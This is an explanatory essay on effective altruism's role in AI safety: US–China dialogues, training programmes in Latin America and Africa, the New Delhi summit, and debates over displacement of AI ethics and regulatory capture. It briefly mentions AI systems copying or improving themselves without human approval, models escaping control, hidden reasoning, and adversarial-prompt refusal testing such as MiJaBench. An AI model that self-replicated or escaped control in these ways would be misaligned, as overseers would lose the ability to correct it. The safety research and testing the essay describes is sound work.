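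The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together senior scientists from China and the West, began in England in October 2023. FAR AI, a Californian research group that has received money from Open Philanthropy, helped organise the early meetings, and a new nonprofit, the Safe AI Forum, later took over. In Beijing in March 2024, participants including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao agreed on "red lines", including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval or help people build weapons of mass destruction. Further meetings followed in Venice that September and in Shanghai in July 2025.

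These statements are not binding, but they show that some of China's most respected computer scientists share the fear of losing control of AI. Yao, for example, had won a Turing Award, computing's highest honour, long before he was invited to a dialogue. Support from such scientists makes it harder to dismiss the fear as peculiar to effective altruism.

### The charge of worsening the rivalry

Some critics say that effective altruism's money has done far more to set the United States against China than to bring them together. Their main evidence is the restrictions on chip exports that Washington introduced in October 2022. Analysts at CSET, a Georgetown think tank funded by Open Philanthropy, had written that control of chipmaking equipment gave America and its allies an advantage, and Ben Buchanan, who came from CSET, helped design the restrictions. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had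 worked for the FTX Future Fund and OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness*, a widely read series of essays in which he argued that the United States had to stay ahead of China in the race to superintelligence.

This can make safety harder to achieve. Companies that think they are in a race have an excuse to skip tests, and Chinese officials have reason to suspect that American talk of safety is meant to hold their country back.

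Defenders reply that the rivalry had other origins. The first Trump administration restricted sales to the telecoms company Huawei in 2019 and pressed the Netherlands to stop exporting its most advanced chipmaking machines to China. In March 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt recommended tighter controls on such equipment. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, was one of the commission's 15 members, so it wasn't entirely separate from the network. Defenders also argue that a comfortable American lead would give companies time to be careful. They also say Open Philanthropy funded CSET partly because it thought security officials paid too little attention to accidents.

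The reply about timing is convincing. Washington would very probably have restricted chips without help from effective altruists, though perhaps later or less precisely. The argument about the lead is much weaker, because it only works if the leader slows down when necessary, and a company that is ahead of China may still be racing another company in San Francisco. People from the same small network were working on both the chip controls and the dialogues. A donor can defend that combination, but a Chinese scientist invited to the dialogues has good reason to ask about it.

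### Japan and Singapore

In 2020, Hong Kong and Singapore were the only cities outside North America, Europe and Australasia with ten or more respondents to the EA Survey. Language was an obvious obstacle in Japan. In March 2023, Rose and Waldmann said they particularly wanted translations into Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese because so few people had applied to make them.

Japan's AI safety community has grown mainly around researchers. AI Safety Tokyo started as a discussion group, and the AI Alignment Network, known as ALIGN, connects Japanese academics with alignment researchers abroad. Neither group describes itself as a branch of effective altruism. Tokyo hosted an international conference on technical AI safety in April 2024. The Japanese government became involved separately. It launched an international process on advanced AI during its 2023 presidency of the G7 group of rich democracies,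 and opened an AI Safety Institute in February 2024.

Singapore held an EAGx conference in 2022 and has a small hub for local AI safety researchers. Its government has had much more influence than either. In April 2025 the government brought together scientists from American, Chinese and other institutions, who produced the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Several participants, including Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, have long-standing links with the safety community. But Singapore also had an obvious interest in hosting talks between America and China, because it trades heavily with both.

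### Australia

Outreach in Australia needed no translations, and Peter Singer had made the movement's founding argument familiar there decades earlier. Australia was among the five countries with the most survey respondents from 2015 to 2020.

Good Ancestors, a charity led by Greg Sadler, turned some of this interest into lobbying. It works on AI and other large-scale risks and coordinates Australians for AI Safety, a campaign that asked the government to set up an AI safety institute and pass an AI law. Sadler has discussed the charity's work on the EA Forum, but it speaks to politicians about Australia's security and future generations and doesn't campaign under effective altruism's name.

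In November 2025 the government announced an Australian AI Safety Institute, to open in early 2026. Good Ancestors had asked for such an institute. However, Australia had already signed the Bletchley declaration in 2023 and promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to cooperate on the science of AI safety. By then, several of its allies had institutes. The campaign may have kept ministers' attention on the issue during the year and a half they then took to act. The government did not grant the campaign's other request that year, and said in December 2025 that it would rely mainly on existing laws.

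## How outreach spread to Latin America, Africa, and South and Southeast Asia

Condor Camp, one of the best-known early programmes in Latin America, brought Brazilian university students together for part of the summer to discuss existential risk. Open Philanthropy first gave it $301,197, and Open Philanthropy's *Condor Camp* (2024) records a further $652,465. The Brazilian university FGV sent seven students to one edition, which focused on AI safety. Two former participants returned as a mentor and a facilitator, and the students also attended a Latin American effective altruism conference.

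In November 2024 the organisers ran a camp in South Africa for 24 people. Condor Camp reported that a third of them then applied for entry-level positions in the field, all of whom passed the first screening and two of whom reached later stages. Others started AI safety groups at the universities of the Witwatersrand and Stellenbosch. During the camp, the number of participants who saw funding as a barrier to entering the field rose from five to ten.

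Condor Camp and the AI Futures Fellowship at ITAM, a university in Mexico City, have both wound down, according to *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*, a 2026 survey of the region by a Brazilian researcher. The survey attributes this to a shortage of senior people, permanent institutions and independent donors. It estimates that Open Philanthropy, the main funder, has given roughly $800,000 to build up the field in the region. That estimate looks too low, since the two grants to Condor Camp alone came to $953,662.

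The collapse of FTX had already ended some outreach in Latin America. It also hurt the field's reputation, and some professors in Brazil, India and Mexico reportedly warned students that AI safety resembled a doomsday cult. Still, about 220 people attended effective altruists' first national conference in Brazil, held in São Paulo in June 2024, and 62 per cent of them were new to the movement. The conference cost about $45 per person, according to *AEBr 2024 Summit Retrospective* (Arruda, 2024).

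Carreras con Impacto ("careers with impact") reaches Spanish-speaking students online. By August 2024 it had received 1,449 applications for its courses on catastrophic risks and accepted 351 people, about two thirds of whom finished. Students then submitted 62 project proposals, and ten projects received 14 weeks of mentoring. Carreras con Impacto says that 63.6 per cent of the people it mentored would not otherwise have learned about cause prioritisation or global catastrophic risks. That percentage matches seven people out of 11, so it is weak evidence about the programme as a whole. More tangibly, two of the people it mentored co-founded the AI Safety Initiative Colombia. The Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, which is based in Spain and covers Latin America, also does research on catastrophic risks in Spanish.

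### Buenos Aires, from first grants to jobs

The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH) is probably the largest AI safety community in Latin America and has published more about its results than most. It started in 2024 around the University of Buenos Aires. In March 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended $77,000 for research scholarships at the university's computer science institute, according to Good Ventures' *AI Safety Argentina* (2025). The scholarships pair students with established researchers for six months. BAISH lists a stipend of $600 a month for 20 hours a week, plus money for computing. Six scholars took part in the second half of 2025, and the next round has places for 15.

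BAISH also runs introductory courses, some of them with small grants from BlueDot Impact. One course lasts 13 weeks and, as BAISH tells applicants, requires good English. The monthly social events draw 50 to 80 people, about half of them newcomers. A 2026 funding appeal, BAISH's *Help the Argentinian AI Safety Community Grow*, gives these totals:

| Level of involvement | People |
|---|---|
| Members of the WhatsApp group | over 250 |
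| Took a course or research workshop | over 80 |
| Won places on outside fellowships or training programmes | 20 |
| Found full-time AI safety jobs | at least 5 |

The five jobs include posts at Apart Research, which runs AI safety hackathons, the evaluation company Equistamp, and 80,000 Hours. Some of the five people are BAISH's own directors, who presumably cared about the subject before they started the group. BAISH says it was "instrumental" in the five jobs, but nobody knows what these people would have done without it. Eight of the 20 members who got places on outside programmes went to ML4Good's camps. The figures for individual programmes add up to more than 20, so some members attended more than one.

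Sixteen volunteers run BAISH, the Buenos Aires hub. Its grants have covered events and daily expenses but cannot be used for salaries, so the directors donated money to hire a part-time operations lead and some community managers. In its 2026 appeal, BAISH asked for $27,000 to pay one and a half senior staff for six months, at a full-time rate of $3,000 a month. At that rate, the estimated $600,000 a year for one safety researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic would pay for 16 full-time senior staff in Buenos Aires.

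An organiser in Colombia ran into the same shortage of staff time. When Apart Research held a hackathon for the Global South, a loose term for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, 179 people applied to join in Bogotá. *Running the Bogota hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety* reports that 33 turned up and 25 of them submitted a report, although most had never done AI safety research before. The event cost $104 per participant. The organiser, who had never attended a hackathon before, concluded that the limit was organisers' time rather than talent or money.

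### Nairobi, Cape Town and Asia

The ILINA Program in Nairobi has run a seminar and a research fellowship for African students and recent graduates since 2022. Cecil Abungu, its coordinator, is a PhD student at Cambridge and an affiliate of the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. ILINA's 2024 call for applications covered AI, pandemics and animal welfare, causes similar to those an EA group in Oxford might choose. Fellows attended a 12-week seminar, then worked on a project for at least 20 hours a week for three months, and received $3,500.

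ILINA later tried to raise the stipend to $12,000 to compete with AI safety fellowships elsewhere. It posted its appeal, *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, on the funding platform Manifund. Donations reach ILINA through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, an American charity that handles money on its behalf.

AI Safety South Africa, in Cape Town, trains researchers and tests AI models. It ran a three-month fellowship on cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems and people can work together. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* says that ten fellows took part, with mentors from institutions including Google DeepMind, MIT and the University of Toronto. Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* says that each place cost around $20,500, 46 per cent of which went on the stipend. The organisers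 wanted to offer a route into research for people who struggle to get British or American visas.

In Asia, Impact Academy has recruited science graduates from India for a fellowship that places them with established AI safety groups. WhiteBox Research in Manila teaches interpretability to beginners. AI Safety Asia works mainly with officials and policymakers, so the people it trains usually already have jobs in their own countries.

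### Who sets the research questions

ILINA's research lists have become more African over time. ILINA Program's *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* (2025) gave applicants six starting points. The first was a list of research ideas that Markus Anderljung of GovAI had published. Another was the question of how to make governments in the Global South more concerned about existential risk, which assumes that they should be.

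That year's seminar also drew mainly on foreign material. In *ILINA 4.0. Seminar Schedule & Syllabus*, Abungu told students that the seminar would refer most often to the United States and the European Union. For the week on catastrophic risk, students had to read a British government paper and a LessWrong post. A paper Abungu had co-written on how advanced AI might affect the Global South was optional.

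ILINA Program's *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)* lists seven research areas for the fellowship's next edition. Three concern poorer countries: how African governments should regulate AI, how European law will affect countries that copy it, and which harms from frontier AI are specific to the Global South. Fellows can choose a local question, but those working on African policy are supposed to pursue a goal set by the programme, which is to help governments act "in ways aligned with AI safety objectives".

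The technical work in Buenos Aires is closer to the international agenda. BAISH's subjects include evaluations of language models and the interpretability of their written reasoning. Following that agenda seems less of a problem here than in policy research, because a technical problem such as hidden reasoning in a model is the same in every country. Beginners also need mentors, and most of the experienced ones work abroad.

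Students sometimes choose local subjects. One of the three AI projects at Carreras con Impacto looked at biometric data protection in Latin America. The other two were a replication of an interpretability study and an assessment of a U.S. plan to share computing power. A team that joined the Bogotá hackathon from Cali studied what language models infer about Colombian identity.

African institutions without obvious links to effective altruism also set agendas for their trainees. Research ICT Africa's *RIA Announces 2026 Africa Just AI Conference Fellows* (2026) describes a fellowship in which four researchers help develop the institute's own "Just AI" framework. The Centre for Intellectual Property and Information Technology Law in Nairobi trained six East Africans in AI policy in 2025, according to its *AI Policy Fellowship Wrap Up Ceremony* (2025). Few people choose their questions freely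 early in their careers, but Research ICT Africa's fellows work within a framework that an African institute wrote, while ILINA's 2025 applicants started from a list by a researcher in Britain.

The Latin American survey describes three possible responses: researchers can fit into Northern institutions, build parallel ones at home, or remake Northern methods for their own purposes. The survey favors the last, which it calls *antropofagia*, after the Brazilian modernists of the 1920s who talked of devouring foreign culture and turning it into something of their own.

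The survey's best example is MiJaBench, which researchers at the Federal University of Goiás in Brazil built to test AI models in English and Portuguese. They used adversarial prompts, a standard method in safety research, to see whether models would produce harmful material about different minority groups. They found that how readily a model refused could change sharply depending on which group the prompt targeted. A test only in English, or on only one minority, could easily have missed this variation.

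### Local institutions or jobs abroad

So far, training in Latin America has mostly supplied workers to organisations elsewhere. Renan Araujo, who co-founded Condor Camp, trained as a lawyer in Brazil, studied at the London School of Economics and now works for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. BAISH names three employers for its five placements, all of them foreign. Some of these jobs can be done remotely, so people who take them don't always have to emigrate. Foreign employers pay better, but they still decide what their staff work on.

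The survey found no university laboratory in Latin America with permanent staff and computing power for technical AI safety, but BAISH lists a sister organisation, FAIR, that does AI safety research at the University of Buenos Aires. There is also a regional network, LANAIS, whose organisers say in BAISH's *LANAIS Launch Event* that they were inspired by the European network ENAIS. These institutions are young, and much of the Argentine research still comes out of weekend hackathons and short workshops.

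When American donors linked to effective altruism pay for nearly every safety programme in a region, local universities may hesitate to join for fear of looking like part of someone else's campaign. According to the survey, national science councils in Brazil, Argentina, Chile and Mexico fund AI research but have no identifiable budget for safety. Until one of them funds safety work, groups that turn down foreign grants will usually have to rely on volunteers.

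ILINA's record is more mixed. Marie Victoire Iradukunda was a research fellow there before she went to Harvard Law School. She seems to have been back with its research team by February 2026, since a "Marie-Ira Ducunda" is introduced alongside her colleagues in the garbled transcript of an event that month. Another ILINA scholar, Gathoni Ireri, also works for the University of Cape Town's AI Initiative, according to Tech Policy Press' *Gathoni Ireri*. These two careers show that people who take this path can stay in Africa or come back, though they are too few to establish how often that happens.

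African researchers had also built their own strong networks. Masakhane works on language technology for African languages, and the Deep Learning Indaba teaches machine learning across the continent. An AI safety group that wants to last could draw on these networks' members and contacts, and would then need less support from San Francisco.

### The New Delhi summit

The India AI Impact Summit, which opened in New Delhi on 16 February 2026, was the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley Park and the first in a developing country. The Bletchley summit had dealt mainly with misuse of the most powerful models and loss of control over them. India organised its summit around "People, Planet and Progress" and divided the work into seven themes. One was safe and trusted AI, and the others included jobs and skills, science, economic development and wider access to computing power.

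Other governments in the Global South had been moving in the same direction. Tech Policy Press' *AGI vs. AAI* reported that officials at a summit in Rwanda in April 2025 talked mostly about practical uses of AI in health, farming and education. Nigeria's communications minister, Bosun Tijani, said African countries needed to be clear about what they wanted to do with AI.

On 20 February 2026, AI Safety South Africa and ILINA held an hour-long roundtable under the summit's "safe and trusted" theme. They asked what those words should mean in Africa, what people on the continent had already done, and who might work together next. They also invited the audience to sign up for news of their programmes.

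The panel in Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026) went beyond the organisers' usual concerns. Philip Thigo, the Kenyan president's special envoy on technology (the transcript spells his name "Tigo"), said he had been discussing safety all day but wanted to redefine existential risk for Africa. He worried about systems that take African data, keep the profits elsewhere and make people dependent on foreign companies. He also feared for democracy and for cultures missing from the models.

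Jonathan Shock of the University of Cape Town talked about election disinformation, which often targets female politicians. Chinasa Okolo, an AI policy specialist at the United Nations, complained that searching databases of AI accidents for "Africa" returns results about African Americans. She recalled talking to a researcher, apparently from ILINA, who was interested in building a better one. A better database would be useful whichever risks a government cares about most, because officials can't regulate harms that nobody has recorded.

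An hour at a five-day summit is not much time, but it shows that groups that developed around existential risk were willing to let an African official tell them publicly that they had defined that risk badly.

### Why countries without frontier models might care

The fullest case for paying attention is *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024), whose two lead authors had worked at ILINA. The paper describes six ways in which AI that matches or exceeds people at economically valuable work could do more damage in poorer countries.

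The first argument concerns trade. Many poor countries earn money abroad because their wages are low. If AI can answer customers' calls or write routine software, a company in a rich country has less reason to send that work to India or Kenya. If robots improve too, poorer countries may also lose factory jobs. They then lose export income, while most of the gains from automation go to the places that own the chips and employ the specialists.

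AI could also make wars deadlier, and Africa had more than 50 armed conflicts between non-state groups in 2017. Weak institutions would give citizens less protection against a ruler who used AI to watch them. People who trust technology a lot may be easier to manipulate. Models from abroad could further marginalize local cultures. Developers might also lose control of a system, with consequences up to human extinction.

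Only this last danger, extinction, depends on a machine acting against its makers' wishes, so someone who thinks that unlikely can still accept the rest of the paper. Extinction is also the danger least specific to poor countries, since it would kill everyone. The argument about unequal harm is much more persuasive for smaller disasters, because a country with few hospitals and a small budget would recover more slowly.

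The survey of Latin America also notes that the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and his co-authors fear resembles the dependence on richer countries that the region's thinkers have long described. On this view, a Brazilian worried about sovereignty and a Californian worried about superintelligence may be describing the same process over different periods.

Sceptics at the New Delhi roundtable replied that other problems were more pressing. Thigo said that African countries had AI strategies but mostly lacked policies, and that many of his colleagues in government thought AI meant ChatGPT. He wanted a few scientists to study models that escape control, but dismissed the chance of "an AI pressing a nuclear button in Africa". Okolo argued that hospitals, teachers' pay and a reliable electricity grid would often do more good than any AI system. An audience member pointed out that 64 per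 cent of Africans had no internet access.

Thigo's remark about the button is a weak argument, because a catastrophe that starts in California or Beijing could still kill people in Nairobi. His point about staff is much better. If a government has five officials who understand AI, each month one of them spends on runaway superintelligence takes time away from work such as a contract for software that marks exams. The official may also have no way to influence the companies building the dangerous systems.

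The main disagreement is over whether countries in the Global South have any influence on AI governance. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) asked what these countries could contribute to governing catastrophic AI risk. *The Global South can't afford to sit out the AI debate*, an opinion article in the Rwandan newspaper The New Times, argued that they should not wait for their infrastructure to catch up, because AI is already affecting decisions in their schools, clinics and banks. The Global Center on AI Governance's *African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* belongs to a network with partners in India and Brazil, which was set up because the bodies that write safety standards are overwhelmingly in richer countries.

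Governments in these regions have made little use of whatever influence they have. Kenya is the only country in the Global South that belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, according to the Latin American survey. India announced its own safety institute in January 2025. No Latin American government operates one, although Brazil has promised an institute that would focus on environmental uses of AI.

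Latin America's AI bills mostly follow the European Union's law, with its risk categories and prohibited uses, but the survey found none with a computing threshold or a rule on loss of control. Brazil's bill goes furthest, with provisions on general-purpose models and on reporting serious incidents. If effective altruist money was meant to get the region's laws to address catastrophic risk, it has had little success so far.

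Some measures would make sense to both sides. Thigo suggested that governments require safety tests and audits in their contracts with AI companies, which want African customers and may accept conditions to get them. Okolo wanted African institutes that could test models independently. Tests in local languages would be especially useful, because safety training that works in English often fails in languages with less training data. A Kenyan ministry could use the results to choose a chatbot for clinics, and a developer in San Francisco could use them to fix a weakness that anyone might exploit. In 2026 there was still no Spanish test on the scale of MiJaBench, and no test for jailbreaks or hate speech in any of Latin America's indigenous languages.

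## Whether warnings about extinction displaced other concerns and favoured large AI companies

Critics in the United States complained that talk of catastrophe took attention from present harms well before African officials raised the point in New Delhi. In the Wired essay *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, Gebru (2022) argued that effective altruism was driving the AI research agenda and "creating a race to proliferate harmful systems".

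The complaint became much more common in 2023. That May, the Center for AI Safety published a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leading scientists and the heads of AI companies signed it. Within weeks, *Nature* ran an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, notes that by then the subject had reached the White House and 10 Downing Street.

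Some critics also argued that rules meant to prevent extinction would protect the biggest AI companies from competition. This claim needs different evidence from the claim that extinction warnings displaced other concerns, and it is better supported.

### The case for displacement

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, said in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that a focus on existential dangers would lead to "fundamentally inappropriate" policies. She feared that lawmakers would neglect bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said this could happen because Congress has so little attention to spare for technology that advocates of AI rules may get only "one shot" before it loses interest.

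His version is the hardest to answer, because it doesn't require anyone in Congress to think that bias is unimportant. Senators could care about both problems but write a law about only the more frightening one. A spokesman for RAND replied that analysts can discuss catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time. That is true of a think tank, which can hire more analysts, but a Senate committee has only limited time each year.

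"Attention" could mean the public's concern, news coverage, research money or legislators' time, and one can decline without the others declining. The direction of causation is also uncertain. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the claim that talk of extinction distracts people by increasing hype and investment. It offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the speed of development then made more people worry about extinction.

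### An experiment with headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides the best evidence on public concern. It reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. All came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies, and the samples were balanced for ideology and gender.

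Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to see five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity, five about its immediate harms, five about its benefits, or, in a control group, none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

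As expected, the extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group.

| Rating of immediate harms | First measured | Repeated in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
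| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the first figure, an increase, is statistically significant at the usual level after correction for the number of hypotheses tested. The fall of 0.42 in perceived impact, which the critics would have predicted, came very close to significance but did not recur in the larger third experiment. People in every group also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

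Hoes and Gilardi report no consistent evidence of distraction, a slightly weaker claim than the one in their title. Still, if a handful of alarming headlines made people care much less about bias or job losses, a study of this size should have detected it.

The experiments are limited evidence about Congress. Participants rated each danger separately, so they could rate all of them highly, whereas a committee chair who schedules a hearing on one subject has to leave out another. Five headlines are also much less exposure than years of briefings from funded experts. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but says it leaves open the effect on institutional agendas, funding and regulation.

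Some people who want more public pressure on AI companies think warnings of extinction are a poor way to get it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that such warnings have not produced lasting public mobilisation, while concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. The study tested messages on 1,063 people. Some of its authors work in advocacy and have an interest in finding messages that work, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the public is preoccupied with extinction.

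### What the news covered

Extinction also takes up a fairly small part of the news about AI's dangers. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 16,312 articles mentioning negative effects of AI, from 27 countries, between January 2022 and October 2024. That period includes the months when warnings of extinction were most prominent.

| Subject | Share of articles |
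|---|---|
| Societal risks, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related risks, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive risks, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Unsafe content, such as sexual images made without consent | 8.3% |
| Existential risks | 7.2% |
| Environmental risks | 1.9% |

An article could count in more than one row. Discrimination appeared in 13 per cent of the articles, nearly twice as many as existential risk. Existential risk appeared in 9.1 per cent of articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8 per cent of those from left-leaning ones.

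The sample covers only articles in English, and the researchers could retrieve about a quarter of those they wanted, largely because of paywalls. A language model sorted the articles, and it put roughly one in seven test items into a clearly wrong category. Each article also counts equally in the shares, whether it is a front-page interview with a frightened scientist or a short item about a chatbot. Because the study gives one figure for the whole period, it can't show whether coverage of discrimination fell in the spring of 2023. Even so, editors who wanted to cover present harms evidently had no trouble doing so.

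### Research money

Gebru's main concern was research, where it is harder to rule out that warnings about extinction displaced other work. Donors with ties to effective altruism would probably have spent their AI safety money on pandemics, farm animals or malaria if the argument about AI had not persuaded them. If so, AI ethics lost little money directly.

Funders also continued to support work on AI's present harms after the extinction statement. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute $1 million over three years. In August 2023 the foundation gave it $1.1 million over two years, an increase of about two thirds in annual support. That November ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for such work. These few grants and one promise show only that funding did not collapse.

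A field can still lose influence even if its funding doesn't fall. If AI safety grows much faster than AI ethics, it will have more staff to answer senators' questions and more fellowships to offer students who haven't yet chosen a subject. Researchers who work only on safety or only on ethics already tend to write papers with others in their own field. Nobody has good data on how many people AI safety recruited who would otherwise have gone into AI ethics, though such data would be more informative than grant figures.

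### Time in Congress and the states

The language of federal bills changed. According to Tech Policy Press' *Roundup of Federal Legislative Proposals that Pertain to Generative AI Part II*, bills in the 2021–22 Congress dealt with harms from data, such as privacy violations, discrimination and market power. In the next Congress, sponsors began to frame their bills in terms of "near-term" and "existential" risk. Britain's summit at Bletchley Park is stronger evidence for the critics. Three of its four discussions of risk concerned misuse, unpredictable advances or loss of control, and only one covered matters like democracy and fairness. The organisers said other international bodies were already dealing with those matters.

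But Congress did not use its one chance at AI regulation to address extinction risk. ETO's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* examined 147 AI provisions that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. (ETO is part of CSET, the think tank that Open Philanthropy funded.) Most of the provisions were in annual defence bills. They mainly ordered studies or supported research and training, and very few placed concrete requirements on AI systems for any reason.

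The first major federal law aimed specifically at AI, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, addresses a present harm, the publication of intimate images without consent, including images made with AI. It was still the only such law in March 2026, according to Loeb & Loeb's *States Forging Ahead With New AI Laws Despite Federal Opposition* (2026). Biden's 2023 executive order also covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, alongside its reporting rule for the largest models.

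State legislatures have been much busier, mostly with other subjects. In Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025), frontier or foundation models account for 2.9 per cent of that year's state AI bills and "AI safety" for 5.4 per cent, while employment alone accounts for 9.6 per cent. MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* counts 144 new state laws, 67 of them about deepfakes. These counts don't measure effort, since one contested bill on frontier models can take more of a legislature's time than a dozen on deepfakes, but they do show that legislators kept passing laws on present harms.

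Congress's record makes it doubtful that it would have passed a strong privacy law in 2023 even if nobody had been talking about extinction. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would make companies assess automated decisions for bias, was first introduced in 2019 and had stalled long before extinction was a respectable subject in Washington.

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, offers a different explanation for the neglect of present harms. She studied six hearings on AI that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Two of them were about journalism and election deepfakes, which is some evidence against the displacement claim. Leach thinks senators did overlook the damage AI was doing, but she attributes this to three ideas that industry witnesses promoted: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies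 must stay ahead of China's. Senator Blumenthal, for example, thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, yet dismissed a pause in AI development because he didn't think a pause would happen.

Leach was looking for industry's influence, so it isn't surprising that she found it. But *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes something similar in reports by AI committees in 18 states, which emphasised benefits over risks and usually discussed the risks briefly and vaguely. Optimism about AI seems to have drawn more attention away from AI ethics than fear did.

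People who warn about extinction can add to that optimism. At one of the hearings, Stuart Russell, who takes the danger very seriously, told senators that artificial general intelligence would be worth at least $14 quadrillion. A senator could easily take that as a reason to develop it faster.

### How a computing threshold affects different developers

Raji feared that licensing would lead to regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain. "There will only be a subset of companies positioned to accommodate a licensing regime," she told Politico, adding that a licence would entrench their monopolies. Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy replied that rules for frontier models would impose costs specifically on companies with "vast resources". He argued that start-ups and independent researchers would gain an advantage, because they build less dangerous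 systems that the rules would not cover.

An example shows where they disagree. Suppose that a rule applies to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, that this much computing costs $100 million, and that safety reports, tests and lawyers cost $5 million per model, whatever its size.

| Developer | Under a reporting duty | Under a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Large company spending $500 million on a new model | Pays 1% extra | Pays 1% extra and waits for approval while its older models earn money |
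| Start-up spending $120 million on its first frontier model | Pays about 4% extra | Pays about 4% extra and waits with nothing to sell |
| Open-model developer spending $120 million | Pays about 4% extra | May be unable to get a licence at all |
| Start-up building an app on someone else's model | Pays nothing directly | Pays nothing directly, but may have fewer suppliers |

An open-model developer publishes its model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can run or alter the model. The developer can describe its safety tests as well as any other company. But if a licence requires it to stop misuse or shut the model down, it can't comply once other people have copies.

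Levine compares OpenAI with the start-up in the last row, and he is right that the rule spares that start-up. Raji worries about the start-up in the second row, which wants to compete with OpenAI directly. A rule can cost OpenAI more in total than it costs this competitor and still protect OpenAI from it. Raji's argument is convincing for licences, because the regulator can refuse one or take a year to decide, and established companies will be better at dealing with the regulator. It is much weaker for a reporting duty, which gives OpenAI little protection because a company that can raise $120 million can probably raise another $5 million.

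If computing halved in price every two years, the $100 million model would cost $25 million after four years, and a fixed computing threshold would start to apply to much smaller companies. The $100 million cost test in California's SB 1047 guarded against this. The bill's successor, SB 53, reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the start-up in the second row would avoid most of them.

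Some supporters of licensing wanted fewer companies at the frontier. Jeff Alstott of RAND circulated a proposal in 2023 that was meant to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced systems. Someone who thinks each extra developer adds to the risk of catastrophe will accept a more concentrated industry in exchange for safety. Raji considers that concentration one of the harms. OpenAI might have profited from Alstott's position, but that alone does not make it regulatory capture.

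### What the companies asked for

If safety rules protect the largest companies, those companies should want them, and in 2023 some did. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked Congress for a licensing system, and Microsoft, its main investor, supported one. Altman also said that new laws should not stop smaller companies, open-source models or small-scale research, a position close to Levine's.

Other companies disagreed. At the same hearing, IBM's Christina Montgomery asked for "precision regulation" of particular uses of AI and opposed regulating the technology itself. William Dally of NVIDIA, which sells AI chips, later told senators that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners", an objection similar to Raji's.

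The companies became less enthusiastic about regulation when legislators wrote bills. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, although it required no licence and exempted nearly all their smaller competitors. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield AI developers from state laws. Republican senators tried that year to block states from regulating AI, but the Senate rejected the proposal. In December President Trump ordered a task force to challenge in court any state laws that were not "minimally burdensome", as Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) reports.

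Anthropic took the other side on several of these questions. It opposed the ban on state laws, endorsed SB 53 and helped fund the group campaigning for stricter rules in the 2026 elections.

This record supports Levine on one point, because companies don't usually fight rules that do them no harm. It doesn't show whether licensing, which no American legislature has enacted, would favour large companies. OpenAI could have wanted a licensing requirement that kept rivals out and still objected to a bill that would let California sue it.

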